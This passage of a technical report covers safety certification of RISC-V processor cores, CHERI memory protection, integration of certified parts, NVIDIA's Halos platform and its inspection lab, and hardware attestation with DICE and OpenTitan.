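None of these certificates makes the evidence public. In *RISC-V processor AIRISC-SAFETY certified »ASIL-D ready« by SGS-TÜV Saar GmbH*, Fraunhofer IMS promises industrial customers the core and its manual. Andes named the assessor and the levels when it announced the D23-SE, but didn't say who may read the supporting analysis.

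These cores are general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators. RISC-V International suggests running a neural network in an isolated part of the chip and treating its output as advice, while a certified control loop has final authority over braking and steering. The certified core would then supervise the AI rather than run it. RISC-V cores already perform supporting tasks in AI hardware, though safety certificates are not the reason for using them there. Richmond and colleagues report that NVIDIA shipped a billion in 2024, many as controllers inside its graphics chips.

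### What a core's certificate leaves to the chipmaker

Andes developed the D23-SE as a safety element out of context, a component that its maker develops and assesses for safety before knowing which product will contain it. Andes therefore had to make assumptions about the rest of the chip, and the chipmaker has to make sure those assumptions are true.

Even the safety level depends on how the chipmaker uses the core. In lock mode, the D23-SE's two processors work in lockstep, which Andes offers for ASIL D. In split mode, they run different programs, which gives more computing power but suits only ASIL B. Something outside the core also has to respond to a lockstep alarm, for example by handing control of the brake to a backup controller.

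A licensed core is only a design. Its failure rate in FIT depends on the factory process, package and operating temperature, so the chipmaker must complete that part of the calculation. Diagnostic coverage can also change as the design is developed into a chip. Engineers write a core as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves in each clock cycle, and software converts this into a netlist, a list of gates and wires. Li Weili, a processor architect at Alibaba's research institute DAMO Academy, told an industry conference that coverage is usually more than 5% lower on the netlist, and sometimes 10% lower. Gasgoo's *Alibaba DAMO Academy’s Li Weili* (2026) reports Li's advice to aim for at least 95% in the RTL if the target is 90%. A loss of ten percentage points would reduce even 95% to 85%, which is too low for ASIL B.

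This matters most for cores without lockstep. Li said that ASIL B designs usually rely on a software test library, short programs that exercise the circuit between normal tasks. The library adds only 10% to 20% to the chip's area, whereas lockstep doubles it. But each test must finish within a few thousand clock cycles to avoid delaying urgent work, and some units, such as the one that predicts which instruction comes next, are hard for any test program to reach. The maker of the finished product has to schedule these tests around the product's normal tasks.

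### How far open-source cores have come

CVA6 is a 64-bit RISC-V core whose source design anyone can download. The OpenHW Foundation, part of the open-source Eclipse Foundation, hosts it. It is a serious candidate for safety work, but it does not yet have the evidence that comes with a certified commercial core. The Eclipse Foundation describes ISO 26262 qualification of CVA6 in a production car as a long-term ambition of Bosch.

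Companies are starting to supply some of the missing parts. Kalnoskas (2026) reports in *Embedded World 2026* that the French defence and electronics company Thales announced that it would contribute a lockstep version. SYSGO, which sells operating systems for safety-critical products, has run its PikeOS hypervisor on CVA6, with Linux in one partition and a separate program in another. SYSGO still lists a "certification gap" between open-source cores and standards such as ISO 26262.

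Publishing the lockstep circuit closes only part of that gap. Someone must still write the failure analysis, inject the faults, record every design change and answer the assessor's questions. A commercial supplier spreads that expense over its customers. With an open core, the first company to pay for the evidence could publish it for its competitors to use or keep it private. RISC-V International's safety group undertakes in its *Charter* to write guidelines on how open-source projects can become fit for qualification.

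### Proving that a processor is correct

In an April 2026 paper making the case for RISC-V in cars, Andreasyan and colleagues argue that an open ISA makes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification, more practical. To verify a processor, engineers need a precise model of each instruction and the source design of the circuit. A solver program then searches for any starting state from which the circuit and the model would produce different results. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is correct for that instruction. Testing cannot establish this because there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a computer checking a billion additions a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

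RISC-V International maintains a model of the instruction set, written in the language Sail. Contributors added 17 extensions to it in 2025, but at the end of that year it still lacked large parts of the features for debugging and for hypervisors, which keep several operating systems apart on one chip. Version 0.10 followed in February 2026, according to the organization's *RISC-V Tech Journal*. The unfinished features matter because Andreasyan and colleagues consider proofs especially valuable for isolation between programs and for control over debug access.

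Their paper argues that such proofs are feasible but reports none of its own. A proof also requires the source design, which an open ISA does not provide. Only the supplier of a commercial RISC-V core, and any customers it gives the source to, can attempt one. A closed supplier can do the same work internally, and Andreasyan and colleagues cite industrial-scale formal verification at Arm, so openness mostly affects who can repeat the proof.

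Their suggestion that proofs of correctness can substantially reduce the diagnostic coverage a chip needs goes too far, because such proofs deal with systematic faults and diagnostic coverage concerns random ones. Formal tools can show that a particular random fault can never reach an output, which lets engineers class it as harmless, but the coverage target stays the same.

### Outside checks and shared tools

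Another argument for open chip designs is that outsiders can scrutinise them. Andreasyan and colleagues contrast RISC-V's public specifications with Arm's confidentiality agreements. The difference is smaller than they suggest because Arm also publishes its instruction manuals, although building a processor from them requires a licence.

Many flaws also can't be seen in the specification. In August 2026, SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* reported that researchers from the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven had carried out Spectre attacks on RISC-V processors from SiFive and T-Head. These attacks exploit the way a fast processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts running them early. Even if the processor discards this early work, traces of secret data can remain. On one chip, the researchers read the operating system's protected memory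 at 338 bytes per second, fast enough to copy a 32-byte encryption key in a tenth of a second.

An ISA defines the result of each instruction but not these traces, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading the RISC-V manual. The researchers demonstrated it on finished chips, as others had done with closed designs. They added that existing software defences do not transfer directly to RISC-V, partly because its processors are so diverse. This diversity gives buyers more choice, but it also means that a fix for one supplier's chip may not protect another's.

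Compilers offer a more practical opportunity for sharing. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, so a bug in the compiler can introduce a systematic fault into a correct program. ISO 26262 therefore requires engineers to assess whether a tool's errors could enter the product and how likely later checks are to catch them. The less likely detection is, the more evidence engineers need that the tool works. Gathering this evidence is called tool qualification.

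SiFive (2026) announced a partnership with the German company HighTec, whose compiler for C, C++ and Rust is qualified up to ASIL D. HighTec also sells a kit of materials that customers use in their own safety arguments. A second supplier, IAR, offers a TÜV SÜD-certified edition of its RISC-V tools, according to SiFive.

Andreasyan and colleagues argue that evidence about a compiler can serve every RISC-V chip with the same subset of instructions, whereas on proprietary architectures it is tied to one vendor. The claim about proprietary architectures is too strong, because HighTec sells qualified versions of its compilers for Arm and for proprietary processors from Infineon and Renesas as well. These compilers are built on the open-source project LLVM, which makes it easier for outsiders to examine how they translate code, but customers still buy the qualification from HighTec.

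### The choice of suppliers

Wasson (2026), in *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn't Just About Ownership*, presents the freedom to change suppliers as the main benefit of RISC-V for carmakers. Wasson heads MIPS, which sells RISC-V technology, but dependence on one supplier is a real problem for carmakers. They build a vehicle platform for more than ten years, and a supplier may raise its prices or drop a chip in that time.

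It is less clear how much work a switch would take. RISC-V International says a carmaker can change suppliers without rebuilding its software. Richmond and colleagues say this is true only of applications, since moving to another vendor's board still requires new drivers and changes to memory layout, timers and pin connections. Some of the safety evidence would also have to be redone, because a new core has different circuits, failure rates and assumptions. Engineers could reuse the hazard analysis and much of the application's test plan, but not the old core's failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA).

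Custom instructions make switching harder still. RISC-V lets a chipmaker add its own, for example to speed up the combination of radar and camera data. Each addition requires new circuitry, which can fail in new ways, and a compiler modified to use it. Andreasyan and colleagues warn that customisation must not invalidate existing certification evidence, and treat this as an open research problem. Andes says its N25F-SE certificate covers all the core's configurable options, but it would not cover an instruction that a customer invents. Another supplier's core would not have that instruction, so a carmaker that relies on it gives up some of the choice that RISC-V was supposed to provide.

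### What certification costs

To compare architectures, Andreasyan and colleagues break down the cost of certification into six parts:

C(total) = C(FMEDA) + C(verification) + C(tools) + C(fault injection) + C(audit) + C(recertification)

The last term covers the work that each software update creates. The model has no term for licence fees or royalties, which is consistent with the authors' view that most of the expense is engineering work. In their example, an ASIL D emergency brake, the failure analysis is the largest item and typically takes experts 6 to 12 months. A free instruction set does not shorten that analysis, because the analysis concerns the particular circuit.

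They also propose a score for the advantage that RISC-V offers:

RCA = αT + βV + γF + δQ

T is the transparency of the ISA, V is how feasible it is to prove that the circuit matches the ISA, F is how feasible it is to prove safety properties, and Q is savings on tools and reused evidence. The four weights sum to 1. Nobody has calibrated either formula with data from real projects, and the paper lists this as future work.

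Calibration would not fix every problem with the score. V and F overlap so much that, with equal weights, formal proof makes up half the total. All four terms also measure things the authors expect openness to improve, and none measures a supplier's record. The score is therefore likely to favour RISC-V before anyone collects data.

Arm's main advantage is its track record. Richmond and colleagues write that established architectures have been used for decades and have mature tools, software libraries and long-term support, while RISC-V still lags in certified compilers and support contracts. Long use has given engineers more time to find errors in the tools and software around a new core, though it doesn't prove that the core itself is correct.

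New suppliers also need time to get certified. Li estimated in September 2026 that certifying a development process and then a product generally takes three to five years. This is one architect's estimate, but Codasip's dates are compatible with it. Its product certificates came 20 months after its process certificate, and that period excludes all the work before the first certificate. Li also called for high-performance RISC-V cores for autonomous driving, which suggests that the certified range is still strongest in small controllers.

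### CHERI, a protection built into the instruction set

An instruction set architecture (ISA) can prevent some software errors from doing harm. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), developed by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, does this for errors in how software uses memory.

Programs find data through pointers, which on an ordinary processor are just numbers that stand for places in memory. Suppose the software for the emergency brake stores a list of detected objects in 1,000 bytes of memory, from address 10,000 to 10,999. If a bug makes the program write 1,004 bytes, the last four overwrite whatever comes next, perhaps the limit on braking force. The processor carries out the write because 11,000 is as valid an address as any other.

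CHERI replaces the plain number with a capability, a pointer that also carries its own limits. In the draft standard from RISC-V International (2024), a capability on a 64-bit processor takes up 128 bits. Half of them hold the address, and the other half hold the permissions and a compressed form of the bounds. A separate hidden bit, the tag, marks the capability as genuine. Before each access, the hardware checks that:

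- the tag is set;
- the permissions allow the operation, such as reading or writing;
- every byte lies within the bounds, so that base ≤ address < top.

For the list of objects, the base is 10,000 and the top is 11,000. A write to byte 10,999 succeeds, but a write to byte 11,000 raises an exception before it can change the braking limit.

Software cannot forge a capability because it cannot set the tag directly. When the system starts, software receives capabilities that cover all of memory, and it derives all others from these. Each derivation can narrow the bounds or permissions but never widen them. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag and the pointer stops working.

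Bounds stop buffer overflows like the one in the example. They don't stop use after free on their own, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back, because the old pointer still has plausible bounds. The system must also find and disable old pointers, and the tags help it tell pointers from other data. CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* says that CHERIoT, a version for small controllers, protects against both errors, even in code written directly in machine instructions.

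CHERI does not prevent a wrong braking calculation or a neural network's mistake about a pedestrian, since both can happen within the permitted memory. Blocking a bad write with an exception does not by itself keep the car safe, so designers still have to decide what the brake should do when its software stops. CHERI also does not replace ECC, because the hardware does not detect every corruption of a capability.

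Part of the memory overhead comes from the format. A one-bit tag for every 128 bits adds about 0.8% to the memory. Pointers double in size, so a linked-list entry that holds one 8-byte number and one pointer grows from 16 bytes to 32, including padding to keep the capability aligned. A neural network's weights are mostly plain numbers, so a gigabyte of them would need only about 8 megabytes for tags.

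The effect on speed has to be measured on each processor. RISC-V International lists low overhead as a design goal and notes that hardware can check the bounds while it calculates the address, but neither point is a measured result. Larger pointers also leave less room for other data in the processor's fast memory.

Software also has to change. The operating system CheriBSD has about 10,000 ready-made packages with CHERI's memory protection and more than 260,000 without it, according to OSnews' *CheriBSD*. In safety-critical software, Wind River is adapting its VxWorks operating system to CHERI on RISC-V (Oliver, 2026, *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance*).

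The RISC-V version is not yet a finished standard. In autumn 2025, RISC-V International's architecture committee was still discussing how to organise and name the extensions. A draft from the first half of 2026 had the status "Stable", which allows limited changes. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development*, a stable text still has to be frozen, pass a 30-day public review and be approved by votes of the technical committee and the board.

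CHERIoT (2025) reported that SCI Semiconductor's first chips were on their way back from the factory, with mass production to follow in 2026. The CHERIoT project plans to align with the RISC-V standard later, in its next major version.

CHERI does not depend on an open instruction set architecture. Wind River had already adapted VxWorks to Morello, an Arm-based prototype, and CHERI Alliance (2026) says designers could add it to Arm, x86 or other architectures. On RISC-V, any member company can help write the specification and any chipmaker can implement it, but members first have to agree on the text.

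## Reusing certified parts across a whole system

Like the Andes core, many of the chips, operating systems and sensors in a car or robot are safety elements out of context, so their safety evidence depends on the suppliers' assumptions about the finished product. ISO 26262 requires suppliers to write these assumptions down as conditions that a buyer can check.

### From assumptions to a safety manual

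A supplier that wants to sell the same braking computer to several carmakers has no vehicle to analyse. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier instead assumes a hazard, such as braking without cause, and gives it a plausible level, such as ASIL D. The supplier also makes assumptions about the rest of the car, including how quickly it must react to a fault and which other safety mechanisms it will have. From these assumptions, the supplier derives safety requirements, designs the computer, analyses its failures and tests it under the assumed conditions. It cannot do tests that need a complete vehicle, but it must declare and justify each omission.

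The supplier then writes a safety manual that states what the part guarantees and which conditions, called assumptions of use, the buyer must meet in return.

The carmaker does the hazard analysis for its own vehicle and compares the results with the supplier's assumptions. If they differ, its engineers analyse the impact. According to the engineering company Embitel, the carmaker can accept a difference that does not affect the safety goals, but otherwise it must change its own safety concept or the supplier must change the part. For example, if the supplier assumed that a car could tolerate a false brake command for 100 milliseconds and the real limit is 50, the carmaker could add a faster check outside the computer.

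Intertek, which sells certification services, says the part's level becomes valid only after this integration. It also says that most integration problems come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures, and that buyers often neglect the manual. It gives no figures, but the point fits how the scheme divides the work.

Unwritten assumptions are harder to catch. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that safety standards require techniques for finding assumptions but only imply that these techniques find them all. It recommends an explicit argument that all assumptions have been found, which an auditor can challenge. This matters more for AI components, whose weaknesses depend on their surroundings. ISO 21448, the standard for shortcomings of specification and performance, also allows development out of context. *Analysis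 of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applied it to software that plans a car's path, and recorded the assumptions of use and the conditions that trigger each weakness.

### Two certified parts and an unsafe brake

Suppose the carmaker buys a braking computer and a brake actuator, each with an ASIL D certificate. When the computer detects an internal fault, it raises an alarm on a dedicated wire within 10 milliseconds. According to its manual, the buyer must connect this wire to a device that can stop the computer's commands. The actuator has no input for such a wire because its supplier assumed that a faulty computer would stop sending messages. Instead, the actuator releases the brake if no valid message arrives for 50 milliseconds.

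A fault makes the computer order full braking on a clear motorway. The computer raises its alarm on time, but nothing is connected to the alarm wire. It keeps sending correctly formatted messages, and the actuator receives them on schedule and keeps braking. The car behind crashes into this one, even though both parts behaved as certified.

If the alarm had cut the computer's network connection, the actuator would have released the brake about 60 milliseconds after the fault. Braking at 9 m/s², the car would have slowed by only 2 km/h. Each supplier knew only its own half of the braking function, so neither could have found the gap, but the carmaker could have found it by comparing the two manuals.

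### Keeping programs from disturbing each other

Parts that share a chip can also harm each other. A car's central computer may run the braking software beside entertainment software that has no ASIL. According to AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes common software specifications, ISO 26262 requires engineers to do one of two things. They must either develop all the software to the highest ASIL on the chip or show that no failure in the less critical software can make the more critical software fail, a property called freedom from interference. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) lists three routes for interference under the standard: memory, timing and execution, and exchange of information.

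For memory, the usual defence is a memory protection unit, a circuit that checks each access against the areas that the running program may use. The operating system groups programs into partitions and sets the limits for each. AUTOSAR warns of several gaps:

- Programs in the same partition can still corrupt each other.
- Software that the operating system treats as trusted is exempt.
- On some chips, the unit checks only the processor core that contains it.

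The last gap is that other cores and the direct memory access controller can bypass the unit. The controller moves data such as camera images without using the processor, and one wrong address could cause it to overwrite the stored limit on braking force with part of an image.

Timing is harder to protect than memory. A program that never touches the braking software's memory can still occupy the processor when the braking software needs it, so AUTOSAR's operating system can limit how long each task runs and how long it holds a shared resource. A separate monitor measures the time between two checkpoints in a program, but only when the program reaches the second one, so it misses a program that hangs in between. Engineers therefore also need a regular check that the program is still running.

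A stricter method is to give the braking software its own processor cores or fixed time slots. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) found that only these two arrangements isolate timing strictly by design. They waste computing power, because a reserved core is idle when the braking software isn't running. Separate cores usually still share a cache and a memory bus, so engineers have to add a margin to the software's worst-case running time.

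*Jiao* (2026) points out that robots built with ROS, a common open-source robotics framework, normally run motor control, perception and the user interface in shared memory, which complicates certification. In its experiment, isolating a control loop that should run 1,000 times a second made the intervals between runs much more regular, with fewer long delays.

Messages between programs can arrive corrupted, late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all. Senders add a checksum and a sequence number, which the receiver checks. These checks would not have helped in the motorway example, where the messages arrived intact and on time but contained the wrong command. AUTOSAR warns that engineers can still build an unsafe system with its mechanisms.

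### Splitting one requirement between two parts

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, and for some software impractical. ISO 26262 therefore allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers give the same safety requirement to two "sufficiently independent" parts (*AD-EYE*, 2019), and each part can then have a lower level. They can split an ASIL D requirement into B and B, C and A, or D and ordinary quality management.

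For example, a carmaker could develop a camera channel and a radar channel, each to ASIL B, and let the car brake hard only when both detect an obstacle. A mistake in one channel alone would then not cause a false emergency stop. But this makes a missed obstacle more likely, because either channel can prevent braking. Engineers therefore have to check a split against every safety goal. Decomposition relaxes only the measures against systematic faults. The targets for random hardware faults stay at ASIL D, so the complete function must still be under 10 FIT.

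Everything depends on the independence of the two parts. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety systems of the Large Hadron Collider, separates a common cause that defeats both protections from their remaining independent failures. In symbols:

P = q(cc) + (1 − q(cc)) × q₁ × q₂

Here q(cc) is the probability of the common cause, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each part fails independently. If q₁ and q₂ are both 1 in 1,000, a common cause that occurs once in 10,000 demands makes joint failure about 100 times more likely than if the parts were fully independent.

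Software is especially prone to common-cause failures. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) graded a nuclear plant's protection system on factors such as separation, testing and safety culture. For one group of components, it put the common-cause share of failures at 4.5% for hardware and 42.9% for software. If one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and 42.9% of failures hit both copies, adding a second copy lowers the chance of failure only to about 1 in 2,300. These shares come from graded judgements about one design, not from counts of failures, so the large difference between hardware and software is more informative than the exact values.

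Freedom from interference is therefore not enough for decomposition. It rules out cascading failures, in which one part brings down another, but not a single cause that brings down both. *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from the open-source car platform Eclipse S-CORE, includes shared libraries, configuration data and the operating system with its scheduler. If the camera and radar channels ran under the same operating system, one scheduling error could stop both. Different sensors, power supplies and software reduce the risk. Part 9 of ISO 26262, which ISO has marked for revision, contains the rules for decomposition and for analysing such failures.

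### How Linux and Zephyr enter safety systems

Open-source operating systems do not fit this scheme well. Safety standards expect developers to write requirements first and then derive the code from them. Many people contributed to Linux, and most of its code existed before anyone tried to write safety requirements for it.

The simplest solution is to keep Linux out of the safety function. Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor, takes control after Linux has started and gives each partition its own cores, memory and devices. The hypervisor then needs its own safety evidence. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considered developing Jailhouse as a safety element out of context and concluded that certification was still far off.

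Another solution is to certify the software that runs on top of the operating system. CODESYS's *Virtual safety control now with FSoE certification* describes a software safety controller, certified by TÜV SÜD, that the company says can perform SIL 3 functions on any 64-bit x86 device with Linux and container software. Since the customer chooses the device and the Linux version, the safety argument cannot depend on one certified version of Linux.

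Red Hat has instead certified a Linux product, its In-Vehicle Operating System. The certification company exida approved it to ASIL B as a safety element out of context, with full release planned for the third quarter of 2025, according to *Red Hat Achieves Milestone With ASIL-B Certified In-Vehicle Operating System* (Murrali, 2025). Red Hat says the evidence includes freedom from interference between critical and non-critical programs. The certificate is tied to particular hardware. IT Brief UK reported that it would cover a Renesas device at launch and a Qualcomm device later. ASIL B alone is too low for the emergency brake, but the operating system could run one of two ASIL B channels if the other channel used different software.

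ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), a Linux Foundation project, develops methods that companies can use in their own safety arguments, but it does not certify Linux. For example, a seminar announced in ELISA's *The SEooC concept driven into extreme* (2024) examined how far development out of context could extend to highly automated cars.

Zephyr is a much smaller open-source operating system for devices such as sensors and motor controllers. It received written approval for its safety concept in 2024, according to Bagnara, Bourjilat and colleagues, and is aiming for SIL 3. It is using a route in IEC 61508 for existing software that was not written to the standard. In the second half of 2026, the Zephyr Project was still working to get part of its kernel certified, including scheduling, memory management and communication between programs. A product that uses other parts of Zephyr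 would need separate evidence for them.

### NVIDIA Halos, one platform for cars and robots

The chipmaker NVIDIA combines many of these techniques in Halos, the most complete attempt so far at a single safety platform for cars and robots. Halos first covered self-driving cars, and NVIDIA launched a version for robots on 22 June 2026.

The hardware is a computer module called IGX Thor. NVIDIA says it contains a safety island with its own power, clocks and connections, and more than 22,000 safety mechanisms across the chip. A buyer can learn little from that count without the diagnostic coverage, which NVIDIA describes only as "high". The company calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning that engineers can use it in a SIL 3 function if the rest of the function meets the SIL 3 requirements. The module's sensor link uses a SIL 2 protocol, so the island's rating alone does not qualify a function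 for SIL 3 if that function relies on a single sensor over the link.

The operating software, Halos Core, comes in two versions. One provides Linux for applications, with small real-time systems on the safety island and a separate microcontroller. The other adds a hypervisor that divides the module into two virtual machines. AI software runs under Linux in one, and safety-critical software runs in the other under QNX, a commercial operating system with a long record in certified products. If the separation works, a crash in the AI software cannot stop the program that limits the robot's speed.

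NVIDIA also suggests splitting a requirement between two processors, such as the graphics processor and the main processor. Because both are on one chip, the robot maker would have to show that a voltage dip, clock fault or overheating cannot make both fail. The module has monitors for all three.

NVIDIA's accounts of the platform's status differ. In its technical article, NVIDIA says that assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland confirm compliance for both cars and robots. In its launch press release, however, NVIDIA (2026) says TÜV Rheinland "is inspecting" IGX Thor and Halos OS, the wider software package, for "certification readiness", building on TÜV SÜD's inspection of the chip and Halos Core under ISO 26262. The press release is more specific, so the robot platform may not have finished certification at launch. Both versions of Halos Core were still in early access.

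Moving from cars to robots also means switching safety standards, from ISO 26262 to IEC 61508. NVIDIA argues that it can extend its existing work because both platforms share development processes and tools. That is reasonable for systematic faults, since ISO 26262 is an adaptation of IEC 61508. But Intertek says anyone who reuses a car part in another industry must revalidate its assumptions and rewrite the safety case, and may have to recalculate its hardware metrics.

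A part certified for a car may run for many more hours in a robot. The power-steering example in the discussion of chip metrics assumed a vehicle life of 9,500 hours, which a robot working round the clock would reach in 13 months. After ten years of continuous running, the chance that the never-tested check in that example has broken would be about 0.9% instead of 0.1%. The safe state also differs, because a car can brake to a standstill, but a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, possibly onto a worker.

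Agility is the first robot company to adopt the platform. It is building IGX Thor and Halos Core into the system that detects people around its humanoid, Digit, and plans to use NVIDIA's inspection lab before a third party carries out the final certification.

### What the inspection lab checks

The lab examines whether companies have integrated Halos correctly. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab to ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) publicised the accreditation on the day of the robot launch, but ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) dates it to 2 January 2025. The current scope, which includes the robot platform, dates from 6 June 2025, and the certificate expires on 2 January 2027.

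According to NVIDIA, an inspection begins with a meeting where the customer receives detailed checklists. Audits follow, each ending with a list of open points, and then the lab issues a report. ANAB's certificate describes the method as a review of documentation. For functional safety, inspectors compare a partner's documents with NVIDIA's own manuals and integration requirements, which are based on standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. For the use of AI, they apply published AI safety documents directly.

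A good report therefore shows a certifier that a partner's documents met these requirements at the time of inspection, but it does not certify the robot. Another accreditation body, PJLA (2025), calls inspection a snapshot that does not ensure ongoing compliance, and contrasts it with the formal assurance of product certification.

NVIDIA calls the programme "Halos Certification" and the products that pass "Halos Certified", which makes it easy to miss that ANAB lists the lab as a second-party body. In the international vocabulary, only a third party can certify. NVIDIA says that outside agencies carry out the final certification, and that TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions and four others recognise the lab as part of their process, but it doesn't say which of their own checks an inspection might replace.

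### Weighing the common platform

The lab works on violated assumptions, which Intertek considers the most common problem, and NVIDIA's engineers know their own assumptions best. A small robot company also gets chip-level evidence that it could hardly produce itself, and a certifier who has studied the platform once can use that knowledge on the next robot. But a systematic fault in Halos Core would be present in every robot that runs it.

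One objection is that NVIDIA's own lab inspects products built on its platform, and NVIDIA benefits when those products succeed. ISO/IEC 17020 allows this. ANAB classes the lab as Type C. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, describes Type C bodies as identifiable but not necessarily separate from a parent company that designs or sells the items they inspect. European Accreditation's *C type inspection body and organization* (2022) explains that the person who designed an item may not inspect it, and that the lab must keep design and inspection responsibilities separate.

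Doug Leonard, ANAB's executive director, says that AI safety evaluation carries weight only if evaluators can demonstrate competence and impartiality against recognised standards, and that accreditation provides this demonstration. This is a fair answer to doubts about the inspectors' conduct, but it does not remove NVIDIA's commercial interest or address whether its manuals are complete. If a manual omits an assumption, a partner can pass every check based on it and still have an unsafe robot. The final certifier could find the omission only by examining the manual itself.

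In March, ISO (2026) published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 that replaces the independence categories Types A, B and C with Type A and "Type non-A". Inspection bodies have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The new edition also strengthens the impartiality requirements, but because it merges B and C, buyers will learn less from a lab's type about how separate it is from its parent company.

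NVIDIA also helps write the standards. It says it holds convenorships for IEC 61508 and for ISO/IEC TS 22440, an emerging standard on AI in functional safety. A convenor leads the drafting group, while national members vote on the text. These groups need people who understand large AI chips, but NVIDIA can now influence the standard, the platform and the inspection. Its role is not evidence that any text favours the company, but it gives other members good reason to read the drafts closely.

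Secrecy is a more practical problem. NVIDIA shares its application note on using IGX and Halos OS for safety only under a non-disclosure agreement. The note appears to be the document that ANAB's certificate lists as the source of the requirements for robots. If so, outside researchers cannot see what the lab measures products against. By contrast, Texas Instruments has published a safety manual for one of its controller families, including the assumed safety requirements. NVIDIA calls Halos "open", but the part it has released as open source is a design for monitoring robots with external cameras.

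Customers may also find it hard to leave Halos. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) presents the platform as a way for a company that makes no robots to gain a central position in the industry. If a robot maker switches to another chip, its Halos inspection report and its work to meet NVIDIA's assumptions lose most of their value. Robot makers can limit this loss by writing their hazard analysis and safety requirements without reference to any particular chip, then checking Halos against them as they would any other component.

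## How a chip can prove what it is running

A product certificate covers one exact configuration, which for a robot means its chip, firmware, operating system and learned model. Any of these can change after the assessment, through a routine update or an intruder replacing a file. The robot's owner cannot see such a change from outside, and a customer or regulator who depends on a machine in a distant data centre cannot inspect the hardware at all. Checking the version number the software reports doesn't help much, because whoever altered the software can also make it report the approved number.

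In attestation, a chip signs a report about the firmware and software it has loaded, and a verifier elsewhere compares the report with a list of approved values.

### From a fixed key to a signed report

The process starts in the root of trust, a small part of the hardware that everything else relies on. Its first code sits in read-only memory, so nobody can change it after manufacture. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes two processes that run when the machine starts, secure boot and measured boot. In secure boot, the fixed code checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and each stage then checks the one after, which keeps out software that the manufacturer never signed. In measured boot, each stage also calculates a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single bit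 of the file produces a completely different number, so the hashes record which signed version started.

The signing key has to depend on the measurements too, or altered firmware could sign a false report. A widely used scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) achieves this with a secret that is unique to each chip. The chip combines the secret with the hash of the first firmware stage, passes on only the result, and repeats the step at each later stage:

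S₁ = F(S₀, H(firmware₁)), S₂ = F(S₁, H(firmware₂))

S₀ is the chip's secret, H is the hash, and F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The chip derives its signing keys from these results. Changing the first stage changes S₁ and every key derived from it, so altered firmware never receives the approved firmware's key.

The verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with the measurements so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier then checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, that the signature is valid, and that the measurements match its list of accepted values, which *EnclaveX* (2026) calls an appraisal policy. For a certified product, the accepted values should be those of the certified configuration.

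### One changed model file

Suppose a delivery robot loads four items. The chip hashes each one and keeps a running value, calculated from the previous running value and the new hash. The values below are invented and shortened to four digits; real ones typically have 64.

| Item loaded | Approved hash | Reported hash | Approved running value | Reported running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 7c1e | 7c1e | 51d0 | 51d0 |
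| Operating system | a093 | a093 | e47b | e47b |
| Machine-learning library | 2f68 | 2f68 | 08c5 | 08c5 |
| Model file | d5b4 | 91ea | 3a9f | c672 |

If someone changes the model file, even by one weight out of billions, the last running value no longer matches the expected one, so the verifier rejects the report. The individual hashes show where the difference is, but not whether the change is an improvement or sabotage.

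Attestation shows which software is loaded, not whether that software is safe. If the approved model overlooks pedestrians in heavy rain, every robot running it will pass the check despite having the same flaw. A matching report can therefore connect an existing certificate to a running machine, but it cannot replace the evidence behind the certificate.

The example also assumes that something measured the model file. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If a program fetches its model after launch, that program has to hash the file and add the result to a report, and the verifier has to trust it to do so. The hash also doesn't change if a bit flips in memory after the file is loaded, so the chip still needs its error-correcting code.

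Engineers must then decide how the system should respond to a mismatch. Blocking startup is reasonable for a parked robot. But if the robot is carrying a load down a ramp, a sudden shutdown is itself a failure that the hazard analysis has to cover.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A flaw in the root of trust may make the reports that depend on it wrong, which is a good reason to let outsiders inspect it. Two open designs are in use or close to being used.

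OpenTitan is a separate security chip with a RISC-V core. Google began the project with outside partners, and the British non-profit lowRISC maintains it. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Nuvoton makes the chip, it ships in Chromebooks, and Google expected to install it in its own data centres later that year. Google also reports that the project has test coverage above 90% and runs more than 40,000 tests a night.

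Some of OpenTitan's protection resembles the redundancy in safety chips. MacDonald and colleagues note that its early boot code stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two numbers differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn a failed check into a passed one.

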